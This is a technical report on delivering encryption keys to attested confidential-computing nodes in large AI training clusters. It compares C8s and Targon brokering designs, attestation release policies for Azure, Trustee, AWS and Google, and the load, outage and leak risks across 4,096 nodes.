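Direct brokering is for customers whose key service cannot encrypt a key with an outside public key. Asad and colleagues describe this limitation as common in cloud key services. AWS and Azure can encrypt a key for an attested machine, but only if the evidence or token is in a format they accept. In direct brokering, the CDS proves its identity to the customer's key service by attestation, receives the key in plaintext and sends it to the pod over an encrypted connection.

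The two modes differ most if an attacker takes over the CDS:

| What the attacker wants | Wrapped brokering | Direct brokering |
|---|---|---|
| Keys the CDS delivered earlier | Not available from the CDS | Not available, because the CDS keeps no copy |
| Keys the CDS delivers during the attack | Only ciphertext | Every key in plaintext |
| False certificates for the network | Can issue them | Can issue them |

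False certificates are a serious danger to a training cluster in both modes. An attacker could use one to pass off a machine as an attested node, and real nodes might then send it training data or parts of the model. The attacker wouldn't need to steal a stored key, but still couldn't decrypt past traffic or break into connections that were already open.

Direct brokering may be riskier than it appears in the table. The customer's key service checks the CDS's evidence but does not receive the pod's, so a compromised CDS could probably request keys without waiting for a pod to ask for them.

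The protection in wrapped mode depends on how thoroughly the deposit service checks each request. A hostile program in a genuine TEE also has a valid hardware signature, so the deposit service needs its own list of approved measurements. If it copied the list from a compromised CDS, its check would add no protection.

Whole-node VMs make an independent check harder. The node's attestation service signs the image's hash and the pod's public key, and it gets its credential from the CDS. Someone with the CDS's signing key might be able to forge this part of the evidence and have the deposit service encrypt the key for them. Giving each pod its own VM prevents this attack, because the hardware then signs a report that covers the pod's public key directly.

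A compromised CDS could also act as a false broker by discarding the deposit service's reply and sending the pod a key that the attacker knows. A signature from the deposit service would let the pod detect the substitution, but Asad and colleagues don't describe one.

### Gaps in the released C8s software

The released software does less than the paper describes. Confidential AI's *c8s* (2026), the project's introduction to version 0.2.4 from August, lists known gaps.

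The most important difference is that the CDS described in the paper never stores application keys in either mode, while in the released software an operator uploads secrets to a store in the CDS. The project's introduction does not mention a deposit service. An attacker who took over the released CDS could presumably read every secret in the store. An earlier edition of Confidential AI's *c8s* listed secret release as future work, so the feature has had little time in use.

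The software also issues certificates without collecting or requiring GPU evidence from the guest. A locked guest gives some protection because it will not work with a GPU that is not in confidential mode. But the certificate contains no proof about the GPUs, so a key rule that relies on it cannot require such proof.

Other gaps affect how an administrator should set up a cluster:

- **Measurements.** By default, the network accepts any machine with a genuine TEE, whatever software it runs. Confidential AI tells production users to set the expected measurements themselves.
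- **Copies of the CDS.** The paper describes two copies that serve requests at the same time. The software runs one by default and keeps the signing key only in memory, so a restart creates a new certificate authority and every workload needs a new certificate. An optional feature passes the key to a successor, but only one copy can be active at a time.
- **Peers.** A node checks that the CDS issued its peer's certificate but does not check which workload the peer runs. It therefore cannot restrict its connections to members of its own training job.

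C8s can also keep model weights on an encrypted disk volume and release the volume's key to attested workloads. Currently, the operator's computer creates that key and saves a copy in a local file. Someone who stole both the file and the volume could read the weights without passing attestation. Confidential AI plans to have a confidential VM generate the key, so that the person who supplies the data never has it.

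### Training traffic between C8s nodes

C8s's encrypted network carries only TCP, the ordinary protocol for internet connections. Large training clusters usually rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the processor. Confidential AI lists encrypted RDMA for training across several nodes as a future feature. For now, the network blocks other protocols between pods instead of letting them through unencrypted.

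The GPUs are a further obstacle. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the same company, found that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data moving between GPUs on different servers has to pass through both servers' processors. The encrypted link between processor and GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding processor threads did not make it faster. A 400-gigabit network card can carry up to 50 gigabytes per second, so much of its capacity could go unused.

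Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard, TDISP, to remove the detour by connecting GPUs and network cards securely to a confidential VM. The platform they tested did not yet support it, and they did not measure traffic between servers. They measured a training overhead of about 10 to 13% on a single server, and this figure does not cover the CDS or its network.

The C8s paper has no measurements and does not give the size of any cluster. It mentions that "a small number of workloads" use the features that control which images may run in a pod's VM. It lists training among the intended uses, but there is no published evidence that C8s can supply keys to a multi-node training job or carry its traffic at a useful speed.

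### A disk key for each Targon VM

Anyone with suitable hardware can join Targon as a host and earn money from it, and hosts remain anonymous. The customer's work therefore runs on a stranger's server. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, explain how Targon gives each host an encrypted VM that the host can start but not open:

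1. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu disk image with GPU drivers and encrypts the copy with a random key for that VM alone. It also calculates the measurement that the VM's boot software should produce, and stores the measurement and the key together in a key broker.

2. The host downloads the VM and starts it on an Intel TDX server, with the GPUs in a protected mode.

3. Early in the boot process, a small program in the VM sends TDX evidence to the broker. The broker forwards it to Intel Trust Authority for verification.

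4. If the evidence is genuine and the measurement matches, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only that VM can use. The program unlocks the disk, and the boot continues. Otherwise, the disk stays encrypted.

When each VM has its own disk key, a stolen key opens only that VM's disk, whereas Secret Network's seed decrypted the whole network's data. A training job still needs shared secrets, such as the dataset key, on many nodes. Patidar and colleagues do not describe how a customer would release a shared secret to a group of VMs.

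After a VM's first successful attestation, the broker records the request's IP address and accepts later requests only from that address. This makes it harder for a host to copy the disk and run the copy somewhere else. But if the host's address changes, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible, along with any checkpoint saved only on its disk.

An internet address also identifies a connection rather than a machine, so a host could put two TDX servers behind the same address and, judging by the checks in the paper, start a copy of the VM on the second.

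### Attestation every 72 minutes

Targon's main addition to single-machine key release is requiring each VM to attest again about every 72 minutes. The requests to attest come from validators, independent participants in the blockchain network that Targon uses to calculate payments.

A validator sends the VM a new nonce. The VM obtains a signed report on its GPUs from NVIDIA's attestation software and includes the report in new TDX evidence. The validator passes the evidence to Targon's broker, which has Intel verify it and then checks the measurements and the GPU report. A VM that fails goes offline immediately, and Kubernetes moves its work to other VMs.

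The boot sequence does not include a GPU report, so the broker releases the disk key on the CPU's evidence alone. The GPU check comes before the VM receives any customer's work.

According to Patidar and colleagues, involving several validators reduces the risk that one party manipulates the results. The benefit is probably small, because the validators have no access of their own to Intel's service and all send their evidence to the same broker, which decides whether the VM passes.

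Repeated attestation catches some problems much better than others:

| What happens after the disk key's release | Likely result of the next check |
|---|---|
| The host turns off a GPU's confidential mode | Fails |
| The VM restarts with altered boot software | Fails, and the VM does not get its disk key either |
| An intruder breaks into the running VM | Passes, because the measurements cover only the boot software |
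| An attacker copies the disk key out of the VM | Passes, unless the attacker also changed something the check covers |

When a VM fails a check, the broker cannot take back the disk key, because the VM already has the key in memory and the disk open. Patidar and colleagues describe removing a failed VM from the pool of available machines, but they don't mention shutting it down or erasing its key. The broker can refuse to release the key again after a restart, but that doesn't protect data the VM has already exposed.

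A problem that starts just after one check can also go undetected until the next, 72 minutes later. In that time, an attacker with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy about 540 gigabytes, enough for the weights of a 270-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

Repeated checks would be more useful if a failure also changed the checkpoint key, so that the failed node could not read later checkpoints. C8s repeats attestation too, at each certificate renewal, and a pod that fails also loses the certificate it needs to connect to other nodes.

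### Hosts with physical access

Patidar and colleagues assume that a host may have full physical control of the server but cannot forge attestation signatures. The TEE.fail attack had disproved this assumption nine months before their paper, which does not discuss the attack. Intel's list of affected processors includes the two generations that Targon's paper recommends.

A host that could forge Intel evidence could obtain the disk key outside the TEE and pass every later check. It could then read the work of any customer whose job Targon placed on that server. The restriction on IP addresses would not stop this, because the request would come from the host's own address. Separate disk keys would still prevent one dishonest host from opening other hosts' disks.

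Asad and colleagues mention TEE.fail and say that C8s does not protect against physical attacks. They trust the company that houses the servers not to tamper with the hardware, even if they do not trust its software or administrators. This assumption is reasonable for an established data centre that could lose a contract, but would be hard to justify for anonymous hosts who join for payment.

### Targon's dependence on Manifold Labs and Intel

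Targon's customers also have to trust Manifold Labs, although Patidar and colleagues do not list it as a trusted party. The company's software creates every disk key, prepares the disk image and sets the expected measurements. The paper refers to the broker as both Intel's and Targon's and does not make clear whose staff could reach the stored keys. Customers cannot yet verify a VM's evidence for themselves, and Patidar and colleagues leave that feature to future work.

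The paper describes Targon as "live and in production" and lists GPU rentals, inference and other computing jobs among its uses. It does not report how many servers Targon has, how long attestation takes or how often attestation fails. It also reports no training runs, so it gives no evidence that hosts in different places could train one model together.

Intel's Trust Authority service has to verify the evidence for every disk key and every later check, and two of the paper's six authors work for Intel. If the service were down, a restarted VM could not unlock its disk. Targon also takes a running VM offline as soon as any part of verification fails, and the paper mentions no grace period. If a missing reply from Intel counts as a failure, an outage of just over an hour could take every VM in the fleet offline.

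Intel could also change the service's terms or close it. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down its older SGX attestation service, which PALÆMON used, and recommended Trust Authority as one of the replacements. Since June 2025, Intel has offered free Trust Authority subscriptions to customers who use TEEs on Microsoft's, Google's or IBM's cloud. Targon's independent hosts are outside those three clouds, so the offer does not appear to cover them.

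## One release rule for a training key in four policy languages

Suppose a company wants to release a checkpoint key only to a node that runs approved image X, has all eight GPUs in confidential mode, and belongs to training job J. The table shows how much of this rule each policy language can express. "If measured first" means that someone has to put the fact into data that the hardware's signature covers, such as a settings file, before a policy can test it.

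| Condition | Azure release policy | Trustee Rego policy | AWS key policy | Google CEL condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | Expressible for containers | If measured first | Expressible | Expressible |
| Eight GPUs in confidential mode | Not expressible | Expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |
| Job J | If measured first | If measured first | Expressible, as a role | Expressible, as a service account |

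The four policies below are illustrations. Their syntax follows the documentation as of October 2026, and the values in angle brackets are placeholders. A company should test any such policy before relying on it.

### The Azure policy

This policy is for containers, because Azure's standard token for a confidential VM does not identify the customer's software.

```json
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [
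    {
      "authority": "https://<attestation provider>",
      "allOf": [
        { "claim": "x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata", "equals": "<hash for image X and job J>" },
        { "claim": "x-ms-compliance-status", "equals": "azure-compliant-uvm" },
        { "claim": "x-ms-attestation-type", "equals": "sevsnpvm" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first condition covers both the image and the job, as long as the customer writes the job's name into the container's configuration before Azure hashes it. No condition covers the GPUs, because Azure Attestation has no documented GPU claims.

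The token format that Kostal and colleagues propose would help because it gives each GPU its own named section, such as `gpu_0`. Azure's policy language can look up fields by name but cannot search a list, so a rule could cover the whole server with eight conditions, one for each GPU's `ear_status`.

The May 2026 version doesn't yet fit this use. Key Vault looks for the wrapping key under `x-ms-runtime`, but the sample token stores it elsewhere. The trust model also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, which GPUs in a training server normally use. In the sample token, the processor's status is affirming, but another claim lists its security version as `OutOfDate`, so a careful policy would test both.

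### The Trustee policy

Of the four, only Trustee can test all three conditions, although for two of them it relies on init-data, the settings file that the guest receives at boot.

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow = false

gpus := [s | some name, s in input.submods; startswith(name, "gpu")]

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["training", "keys", "checkpoint-j"]

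    cpu := input.submods.cpu0
    cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    cpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"].init_data == "<value for X and J>"

    count(gpus) == 8
    every gpu in gpus { gpu["ear.status"] == "affirming" }
}
```

The policy assumes that GPU section names begin with `gpu`, by analogy with `cpu0`, so an administrator should check this assumption against a real token. The `count` line is essential because `every` is also true for an empty list, so without it a node with no GPU evidence would pass.

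An affirming status doesn't show which confidential mode a GPU is in. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires all GPUs on a node to be in confidential mode and lists two settings, `on` and `ppcie`. A company that accepts only one of them would need a more specific condition.

The init-data has to identify the image and the job. confidential-devhub's *Restrict resource access in Trustee*, a tutorial with a working example, distinguishes pods by adding a line such as `pod_name = "pod1"` to each file. A training company could add `job = "J"` in the same way. On the tutorial's Azure guests, the policy compares a virtual TPM register instead of the file's own hash:

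PCR8 = SHA-256(32 zero bytes ‖ SHA-256(file)),

where ‖ means joining the two values.

The tutorial's init-data contains only the address of the rules for checking image signatures, and Trustee stores the rules themselves as a resource. Someone who replaced that resource could admit a different image without changing the init-data's hash. To restrict the key to image X, the company should put the image's hash in the init-data itself. If it keeps the address, the resource policy needs a second `allow` rule for the signature rules, because Trustee applies that policy to the guest's request for them.

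### The AWS policy

This statement combines two measurements with an IAM role:

```json
{
  "Sid": "CheckpointKeyForJobJ",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/job-j" },
  "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "<boot program of image X>",
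      "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "<approved command line>"
    }
  }
}
```

Both registers have to match the values in the key policy. According to AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*, each value must be a lower-case hexadecimal string, and a request without an attestation document fails the condition. The policy still needs `Deny` statements to block other permissions that bypass attestation.

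The role is weaker evidence than a measurement. It shows that an administrator allowed this machine to act for job J, so anyone who can assign the role can add a machine that runs image X. The policy cannot check the GPUs because the attestation document has no claims about them.

### The Google condition

Google's token has claims for nearly everything in the rule:

```text
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
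&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:<image X>"
&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
&& size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
&& "job-j@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
     in assertion.google_service_accounts
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
&& size(assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus) == 8
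```

The last line is valid CEL but can never be true. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* states that Confidential Space supports only one GPU claim, so this condition would refuse every node. With `1` in place of `8`, the condition would work on Google's single-GPU machines.

The two lines that end in `== 0` reject a container whose operator has replaced its commands or environment variables. Google Cloud's example for service accounts leaves out the quotation marks that CEL needs to read the account's address as text.

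### Conditions on 4,096 nodes

The company might also want rules for the whole group:

- The key goes to exactly these 4,096 nodes.
- No node receives it twice.
- No node receives it until all 4,096 have passed attestation.
- All the nodes are on one approved network.

A policy whose only inputs are a request *r* and a token *t* always makes the same decision *P*(*r*, *t*) for the same *r* and *t*. Suppose node 17 has received the key and repeats its request with the same token. The policy allows the request again, but the second rule requires a refusal. A new token would not help because it describes the node, not the broker's earlier releases.

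Waiting for the whole group raises the same problem. Node 17's token is identical whether all of the other 4,095 nodes have passed or none has, but the broker should release the key only in the first case.

A policy can use a list of approved machines to enforce half of the first rule, that no other node receives the key. Azure and Google tokens both include the VM's ID. In Azure's policy language, 4,096 VM IDs would take about 320 kilobytes, at 78 bytes per condition, and the company would have to test whether Key Vault accepts a policy that large. It would also have to edit the list whenever a replacement VM had a new ID. The list cannot show that all 4,096 nodes are present.

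The network rule is easier if the company chooses the network in advance, because the broker can then check each node separately. The broker still needs a trustworthy statement of which network the node is connected to. Google's token includes the VM's project and zone, but the zone does not identify the network. The hardware measurements in these policies cover software and settings but not cabling, so the statement has to come from the cloud provider or another trusted party. A node on the approved network could also have a second connection to a different network.

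### Stored state and a trusted coordinator

A broker can enforce the group rules if it keeps a record of its decisions. For example, it could keep a table with one row per node and mark a node's row when it releases the key to that node. Checking and marking the row must be a single step, or two copies of the broker could both find the row unmarked and release the key twice. The company also has to decide what counts as a second release, since a node that reboots after a fault needs the key again.

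Alternatively, a trusted coordinator can keep the record and sign a claim such as "all 4,096 nodes of job J have passed", which the broker's policy can test like any other claim. Edgeless Systems describes a similar program, the Contrast Coordinator, which gives a pod a certificate if the pod's evidence matches one of a list of permitted init-data files. It checks each pod separately, so a coordinator for a training job would also have to count the nodes and record which ones it had admitted.

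Adding a coordinator's claim is awkward in three of the four systems. An Azure policy accepts a token from any one of its listed authorities, so it cannot require tokens from both Azure Attestation and the coordinator. The coordinator would have to issue a single token with all the necessary claims. AWS KMS accepts attestation documents only from AWS's own systems, and the Google condition tests a single token.

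A simpler method works in all four languages. The company keeps the key disabled, or leaves out the rule that releases it, until the coordinator has verified every node. The coordinator then enables the key or adds the rule. This protects against an early release only if nobody else has permission to do either.

Trustee's obstacle is the input to the policy rather than Rego, which Open Policy Agent describes as able to express "almost any kind of rule". A Rego policy could compare a list of verified nodes with a list of expected ones, but Trustee would first have to supply the list of verified nodes.

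### Small languages and Rego

In Azure's language, removing a claim from a token can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse, because Microsoft specifies that a condition fails if its claim is missing, and the language has no general "not". Small policies are also easy to test completely. The Azure policy above has three conditions, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false to test, and only one should release the key.

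Rego can express the GPU rule, but it allows more dangerous mistakes. The policy in the confidential-devhub tutorial has one rule for each of two protected secrets and a third that releases every other secret to any guest with an affirming status. It recognises a protected secret by the name at position 2 of its path, but Confidential Containers' current documentation describes the path as a list, which would put that name at position 1.

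Suppose an administrator adapts the policy to the new path format but forgets to change the number. Neither protected secret matches its own rule any more. The first two rules fail safely, but the `not` conditions in the third rule now hold for both secrets, so that rule releases them to any affirming guest as if they were ordinary secrets.

Small differences in wording also change which statuses a policy accepts. Examples in an older edition of the Confidential Containers documentation release a secret if the status is not "contraindicated". That condition accepts "warning" and "none" as well as "affirming", which is the only status the policy above accepts.

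A simple language doesn't prevent every error. One of Microsoft's examples for Intel SGX is supposed to accept either the program's signer or its measurement, but it uses `allOf`, which requires both, so it would refuse some legitimate programs. Another begins with `allOf` where the formal grammar requires `anyOf`, so Key Vault might reject the policy altogether. A Rego mistake can also fail safely. Red Hat recorded a fault in which pods never started because a sample init-data file lacked three `import` lines.

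Reviewers of a Trustee rule also have more to read. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* lists separate configuration records for the CPU attestation policy, the GPU attestation policy, the resource policy and the reference values, and the meaning of "affirming" in the resource policy depends on the other three.

For this checkpoint key, Rego is worth the risk because the other three languages cannot test eight GPUs. The company should write rules that list what to allow, without using `not`. It can also remove one required field at a time from a token that passes and confirm that Trustee refuses every altered version.

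### Replacing image X

When the company replaces image X with image Y, the policy has to accept both for a time, because removing X too early or adding Y too late would lock out healthy nodes. The safe order is to add Y, update the nodes, and then remove X.

If the operator updates 4,096 nodes in batches of 64 and each batch takes 15 minutes, the update takes 16 hours. If the company is replacing X because of a security flaw, an attacker can still use the flawed image to request the key during those 16 hours.

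Each language has its own way to accept both images:

- **Azure.** The policy can list the same authority twice, once with each hash. A comment in Microsoft's sample policy confirms that one authority can have several rules. This avoids nested conditions, on which Microsoft's pages disagree.
- **Trustee.** The resource policy can test whether the init-data value is in a set of two. In the confidential-devhub tutorial, the administrator also adds the new value to the reference values and restarts Trustee to load the changes. With only one copy of Trustee running, a restart could briefly interrupt key release.
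- **AWS.** A condition can contain a list of values, as Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize Nitro Enclaves* shows for PCR0. If PCR4 and PCR12 both change, two lists would accept four combinations, including the old boot program with the new command line. Two separate `Allow` statements would accept only the intended pairs.
- **Google.** The condition can list both image hashes. It can also accept any image signed with a particular key, so that updates don't require a policy change, but old signed images would then keep passing.

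How soon the removal of X takes effect also depends on where the administrator makes the change. If Trustee's resource policy no longer accepts X's init-data value, Trustee refuses the next request from a node with that value. If the administrator removes only the reference value, the change affects only new attestations, and a guest with an existing token can keep using it until it expires. With the eight-hour lifetime of Trustee's sample token, the 16-hour exposure could grow to 24 hours.

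The result can also change without any edit to the policy, because Google's system images can lose their labels as they age. An image has the `LATEST` label for about a month. Google Cloud advises against requiring that label for long-running workloads, because a node could fail attestation at its next token refresh. The `STABLE` label lasts about six months, and from 1 April 2027 Google will remove it when that period ends. A company should therefore check an image's age before starting a long training run.

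### The cases compared

The last column gives the time limit on an attestation result, or the nearest equivalent. Keys that a machine has already received can remain usable after that limit.

| Case | Who verifies | Who holds the key | Who can change the policy | How long a result stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Secure Key Release | Azure Attestation | Key Vault or Managed HSM | Accounts that can update the key, unless the policy is immutable | 8 hours |
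| Trustee | The customer's Trustee, with NVIDIA's service for GPUs by default | Trustee or its storage service | Holder of the administrator key, or anyone who can edit the operator's ConfigMaps | Configurable; 8 hours in the sample token |
| AWS KMS | AWS KMS | AWS KMS | Anyone with permission to replace the key policy | 5 minutes |
| Google Confidential Space | Google, or Intel for TDX machines | Cloud KMS | Administrators of the identity pool and the key | 1 hour in the sample token |
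| PALÆMON | PALÆMON | PALÆMON's enclave | The policy board | One program start |
| Google's two coordinators (retired) | Each coordinator's AWS KMS | Each coordinator held one part | Each coordinator, for its own part | 5 minutes, but enclaves cached keys for 8 hours |
| Secret Network in 2022 | Intel and the existing nodes | Every node | The network, through software upgrades | No limit, because nodes kept a sealed copy |
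| C8s | Its certificate service, and the customer's deposit service in the published design | The deposit service in the design; the certificate service in the released software | The cluster's operator | Hours, until the certificate expires |
| Targon | Intel and Targon's broker | Targon's broker | Manifold Labs | About 72 minutes, until the next check |

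## Supplying keys to thousands of training nodes

A single machine can usually wait for its keys. In a training cluster, thousands of nodes may request keys at the same moment, and one node without its keys can hold up all the others. If the nodes share a key, any one of them could also leak it.

For example, a cluster of 32,768 GPUs with eight per node has 4,096 nodes. Each node needs three keys at start-up: one for the dataset, one for the checkpoints and one for traffic between nodes. A full start therefore takes 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 key requests.

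### Start-up load

Startup takes at least as long as the number of requests divided by the rate the key service permits. The table uses the mid-2026 default limits in Microsoft's list of Azure service limits and AWS's *Request quotas*. Microsoft's list has no entry for key release, which presumably counts under "all other transactions".

| Key service | Permitted rate | Time for 12,288 requests |
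|---|---|---|
| Azure Key Vault, 2,048-bit RSA keys in one vault | 2,000 per 10 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Azure Key Vault, 3,072-bit RSA keys in one vault | 500 per 10 seconds | 4.1 minutes |
| Azure Key Vault, 4,096-bit RSA keys in one vault | 250 per 10 seconds | 8.2 minutes |
| AWS KMS, symmetric keys, most regions | 10,000 per second | 1.2 seconds |
| AWS KMS, symmetric keys, N. Virginia, Oregon and Ireland | 100,000 per second | 0.1 seconds |
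| AWS KMS, keys in a separate store outside the standard service | 1,800 per second | 6.8 seconds |

Even the slowest case in the table adds only eight minutes to a run that lasts weeks, so load is not a real obstacle on these services. A company could keep each of the three 2,048-bit keys in a separate vault and finish in about 20 seconds. Microsoft caps a whole subscription at five times the limit for one vault, which would be enough for three vaults. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* gives an example with a subscription cap half as high, and the start would then take 25 seconds.

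A badly chosen retry setting could do more harm than the limit itself. A vault over its limit rejects requests, and Microsoft's guidance suggests retrying after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. A node that made only these five retries would give up after 31 seconds. If all the nodes started together, one vault could have answered at most 8,000 of the 12,288 requests by then, and more than 4,000 would fail. The nodes should keep retrying for several minutes and vary their waits at random so that they don't all retry at once.

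On AWS, the quota covers everything the account does with symmetric keys in that region, including requests that other AWS services make on its behalf. If the training data is in S3, AWS's storage service, and S3 encrypts it through KMS, reading a file can require one `Decrypt` request. Nodes that each read three small files per second would exceed the quota in most regions. The company can store the data in larger files or ask AWS for a higher quota.

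Managed HSM does not limit cryptographic requests, so its speed depends on the hardware. Microsoft's capacity guide, in the edition for Azure's Chinese cloud, lists measured speeds for many operations but not for key release. The start would take 11 seconds if release were as fast as unwrapping with a 2,048-bit RSA key (1,100 per second), but 20 minutes if it were as slow as backing up a key (10 per second). A company should measure the release speed before it relies on the service or on a broker that it runs itself, such as Trustee, which would have to answer 205 requests per second to finish in a minute.

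Each node also has to pass attestation, but it can use one Azure token for all three keys. The cluster therefore needs 4,096 attestations, or about 68 per second to finish in a minute. Azure also attests each confidential VM at boot, so a cold start of the whole cluster would roughly double that number. Microsoft's FAQ for Azure Attestation gives no request limit.

Creating the nodes' managed identities can take longer than releasing their keys. Microsoft allows a subscription to create 80 identities every 20 seconds in one region, so creating 4,096 would take 17 minutes. This setup happens only once, and giving all nodes one identity would avoid the wait. But withdrawing the `release` permission from one node would then affect the rest. Managed HSM makes separate permissions even harder, because it allows only 10 role assignments for each key.

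### Interruptions during a broker outage

Nodes that are already running can keep training through a broker outage, but a replacement node cannot get its keys until the broker is back. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, notes that one failed component can halt an entire job.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) provides the closest match to the example, reporting 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, 4,096 nodes would have 9.4 interruptions per day, or about one every two and a half hours.

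Suppose that failures are independent and equally likely at any time. With λ interruptions per hour, the chance that an outage of *t* hours meets at least one is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Here λ = 9.4 / 24 = 0.39, so the chance for a three-hour outage is 1 − e^(−1.18), or 69%.

Other clusters have had higher rates. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts this at one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) confirms Meta's figure and also reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster. The last column applies each rate to the 4,096-node example.

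| Cluster | Events per 1,000 nodes per day | Chance that a three-hour outage meets one |
|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | 2.3 | 69% |
| Up to 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 | 3.8 | 86% |
| 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* | 4.9 | 92% |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because companies count failures differently. *Mycroft* (2025) cites one failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, ByteDance's ByteRobust system detected more than 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. The job still spent 97% of its time training, so most of those failures cannot have stopped it for long.

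Treating failures as independent is also a simplification. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven machines. If failures come in clusters, more outages will pass without a failure, but some may coincide with several. A bigger problem is that a single event, such as a power loss at a data centre, could cause both the outage and the failures.

Some interruptions don't require the broker. If the training program crashes but its VM keeps running, a small separate program in the VM can hold the keys and give them to the training program when it restarts. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, 78% of interruptions were hardware-related. If only those required a new or rebooted node, the chance would fall from 69% to 60%.

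If every interruption required the broker and the whole job then stopped until the outage ended, the job would lose an average of 1.2 hours, or about 40,000 GPU-hours, per three-hour broker outage. That average includes outages during which no interruption occurs.

Spare nodes can keep the job running through an outage if they have passed attestation and received their keys beforehand. With four spares, the job would stop only if five or more nodes failed within the three hours. At 9.4 failures per day, the chance of that is about 0.7%. The four spares take up only 32 GPUs, a thousandth of the cluster.

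The need for spares grows with the size of the cluster. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have 29 interruptions per day, and there would be a 97% chance of at least one during a three-hour outage.

A verifier outage may be shorter than a key store outage. If one region of Azure Attestation goes down, Microsoft redirects new requests to a paired region without any action by the customer. Open connections fail, so the nodes using them have to retry.

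### The chance that one node leaks a shared key

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker compromises a particular node during the run and takes its keys. If compromises are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* nodes leaks a shared key is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.0001 and *N* = 4,096, this is 1 − 0.9999^4,096, or about 34% for the cluster, even though a one-in-10,000 risk might be acceptable for a single server.

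| Chance of compromise for each node | Chance that a shared key leaks |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

To keep the cluster's risk below 1%, each node's risk would have to be below about 1 in 400,000. The values of *p* are illustrative, and a company would have little evidence for choosing a real one.

Replacement nodes add to *N*. If hardware failures required 7.3 new nodes per day for 60 days, about 4,540 nodes would hold the key at some point, and the risk would rise from 34% to 36%.

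The independence assumption matters more here than in the outage calculation because all the nodes run the same software, and a flaw in it may let an attacker into every node or none. If nodes are always compromised together, the chance of a leak is *p*, or 0.01%, however many nodes there are. For a fixed *p*, the real figure is therefore probably between 0.01% and 34%. But a shared flaw also exposes every key on every node, so the resulting leak is worse.

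### Separate wrapping and separate keys

Wrapping the key separately for each node does not reduce this risk. For nodes 1 to 4,096, the broker sends:

Enc(*pk*₁, *K*), Enc(*pk*₂, *K*), …, Enc(*pk*₄₀₉₆, *K*)

These 4,096 ciphertexts all differ, and someone who intercepts one cannot read it. But every node recovers the same *K*, so an attacker who controls node 17 can decrypt everything encrypted with *K* without opening the ciphertext for node 18.

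C8s deliberately uses this method when it encrypts a customer's request for a group of machines. Asad and colleagues want any machine in the group to be able to read the request, so that it still gets an answer if another machine stops. Each extra recipient adds only about 64 bytes. But because every recipient can open the whole message, each one is also another place where the request could be exposed.

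Using different keys for different parts of the data limits the damage from a leaked key. Large jobs already divide their checkpoints and datasets into parts called shards. If each node had its own key for one checkpoint shard, the chance that some node leaks a key would still be 34%, but a leaked key would open only 1/4,096 of each checkpoint.

The benefit of separate keys depends on how the job divides the model. In some layouts, each node stores one shard but temporarily collects the others as it computes. A compromised node could then copy most of the model from its own memory, whatever keys it had. Separate keys would still protect the stored checkpoints and older versions of the weights, but not the weights that pass through the node.

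Other layouts limit each node to one section of the model. Suppose the job has 16 sections, each with 256 nodes and its own checkpoint key. A thief would need to compromise at least one node in each of the 16 groups to steal the whole model. The chance of a compromise in any one group is 2.5%. If compromises are independent, the chance for all 16 is practically zero, but a shared software flaw would remove this protection.

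Each node could receive keys only for the dataset shards it is about to read. This works best if the job reads the data once. If the job makes several passes and reshuffles the data each time, a node gradually collects keys to more of the dataset.

The key services were designed for fewer keys. Key Vault lets a customer create 10 HSM-backed keys every 10 seconds in one vault, so creating 4,096 keys would take about 68 minutes. A Managed HSM instance holds at most 5,000 keys, so it could store a checkpoint key for every node, but not a dataset key for each as well.

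The usual solution is to wrap all the shard keys under one master key. On Azure, this can undo the separation, because a node that receives the exported master key could unwrap every shard key it can find. On AWS, the master key stays in KMS, but a node whose role is allowed to use it can submit any node's wrapped data key for decryption. A component between the nodes and the key service therefore has to check which shards belong to which node.

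### Direct requests from every node

In the simplest arrangement, each node passes attestation and requests all three keys directly from the broker, as a single machine would. A replacement node does the same.

Starting all the nodes takes 12,288 key requests, and replacing one takes three. All nodes hold the same keys, so the exposure is the full 34%. During a three-hour outage, running nodes continue training, but replacement nodes have to wait for their keys.

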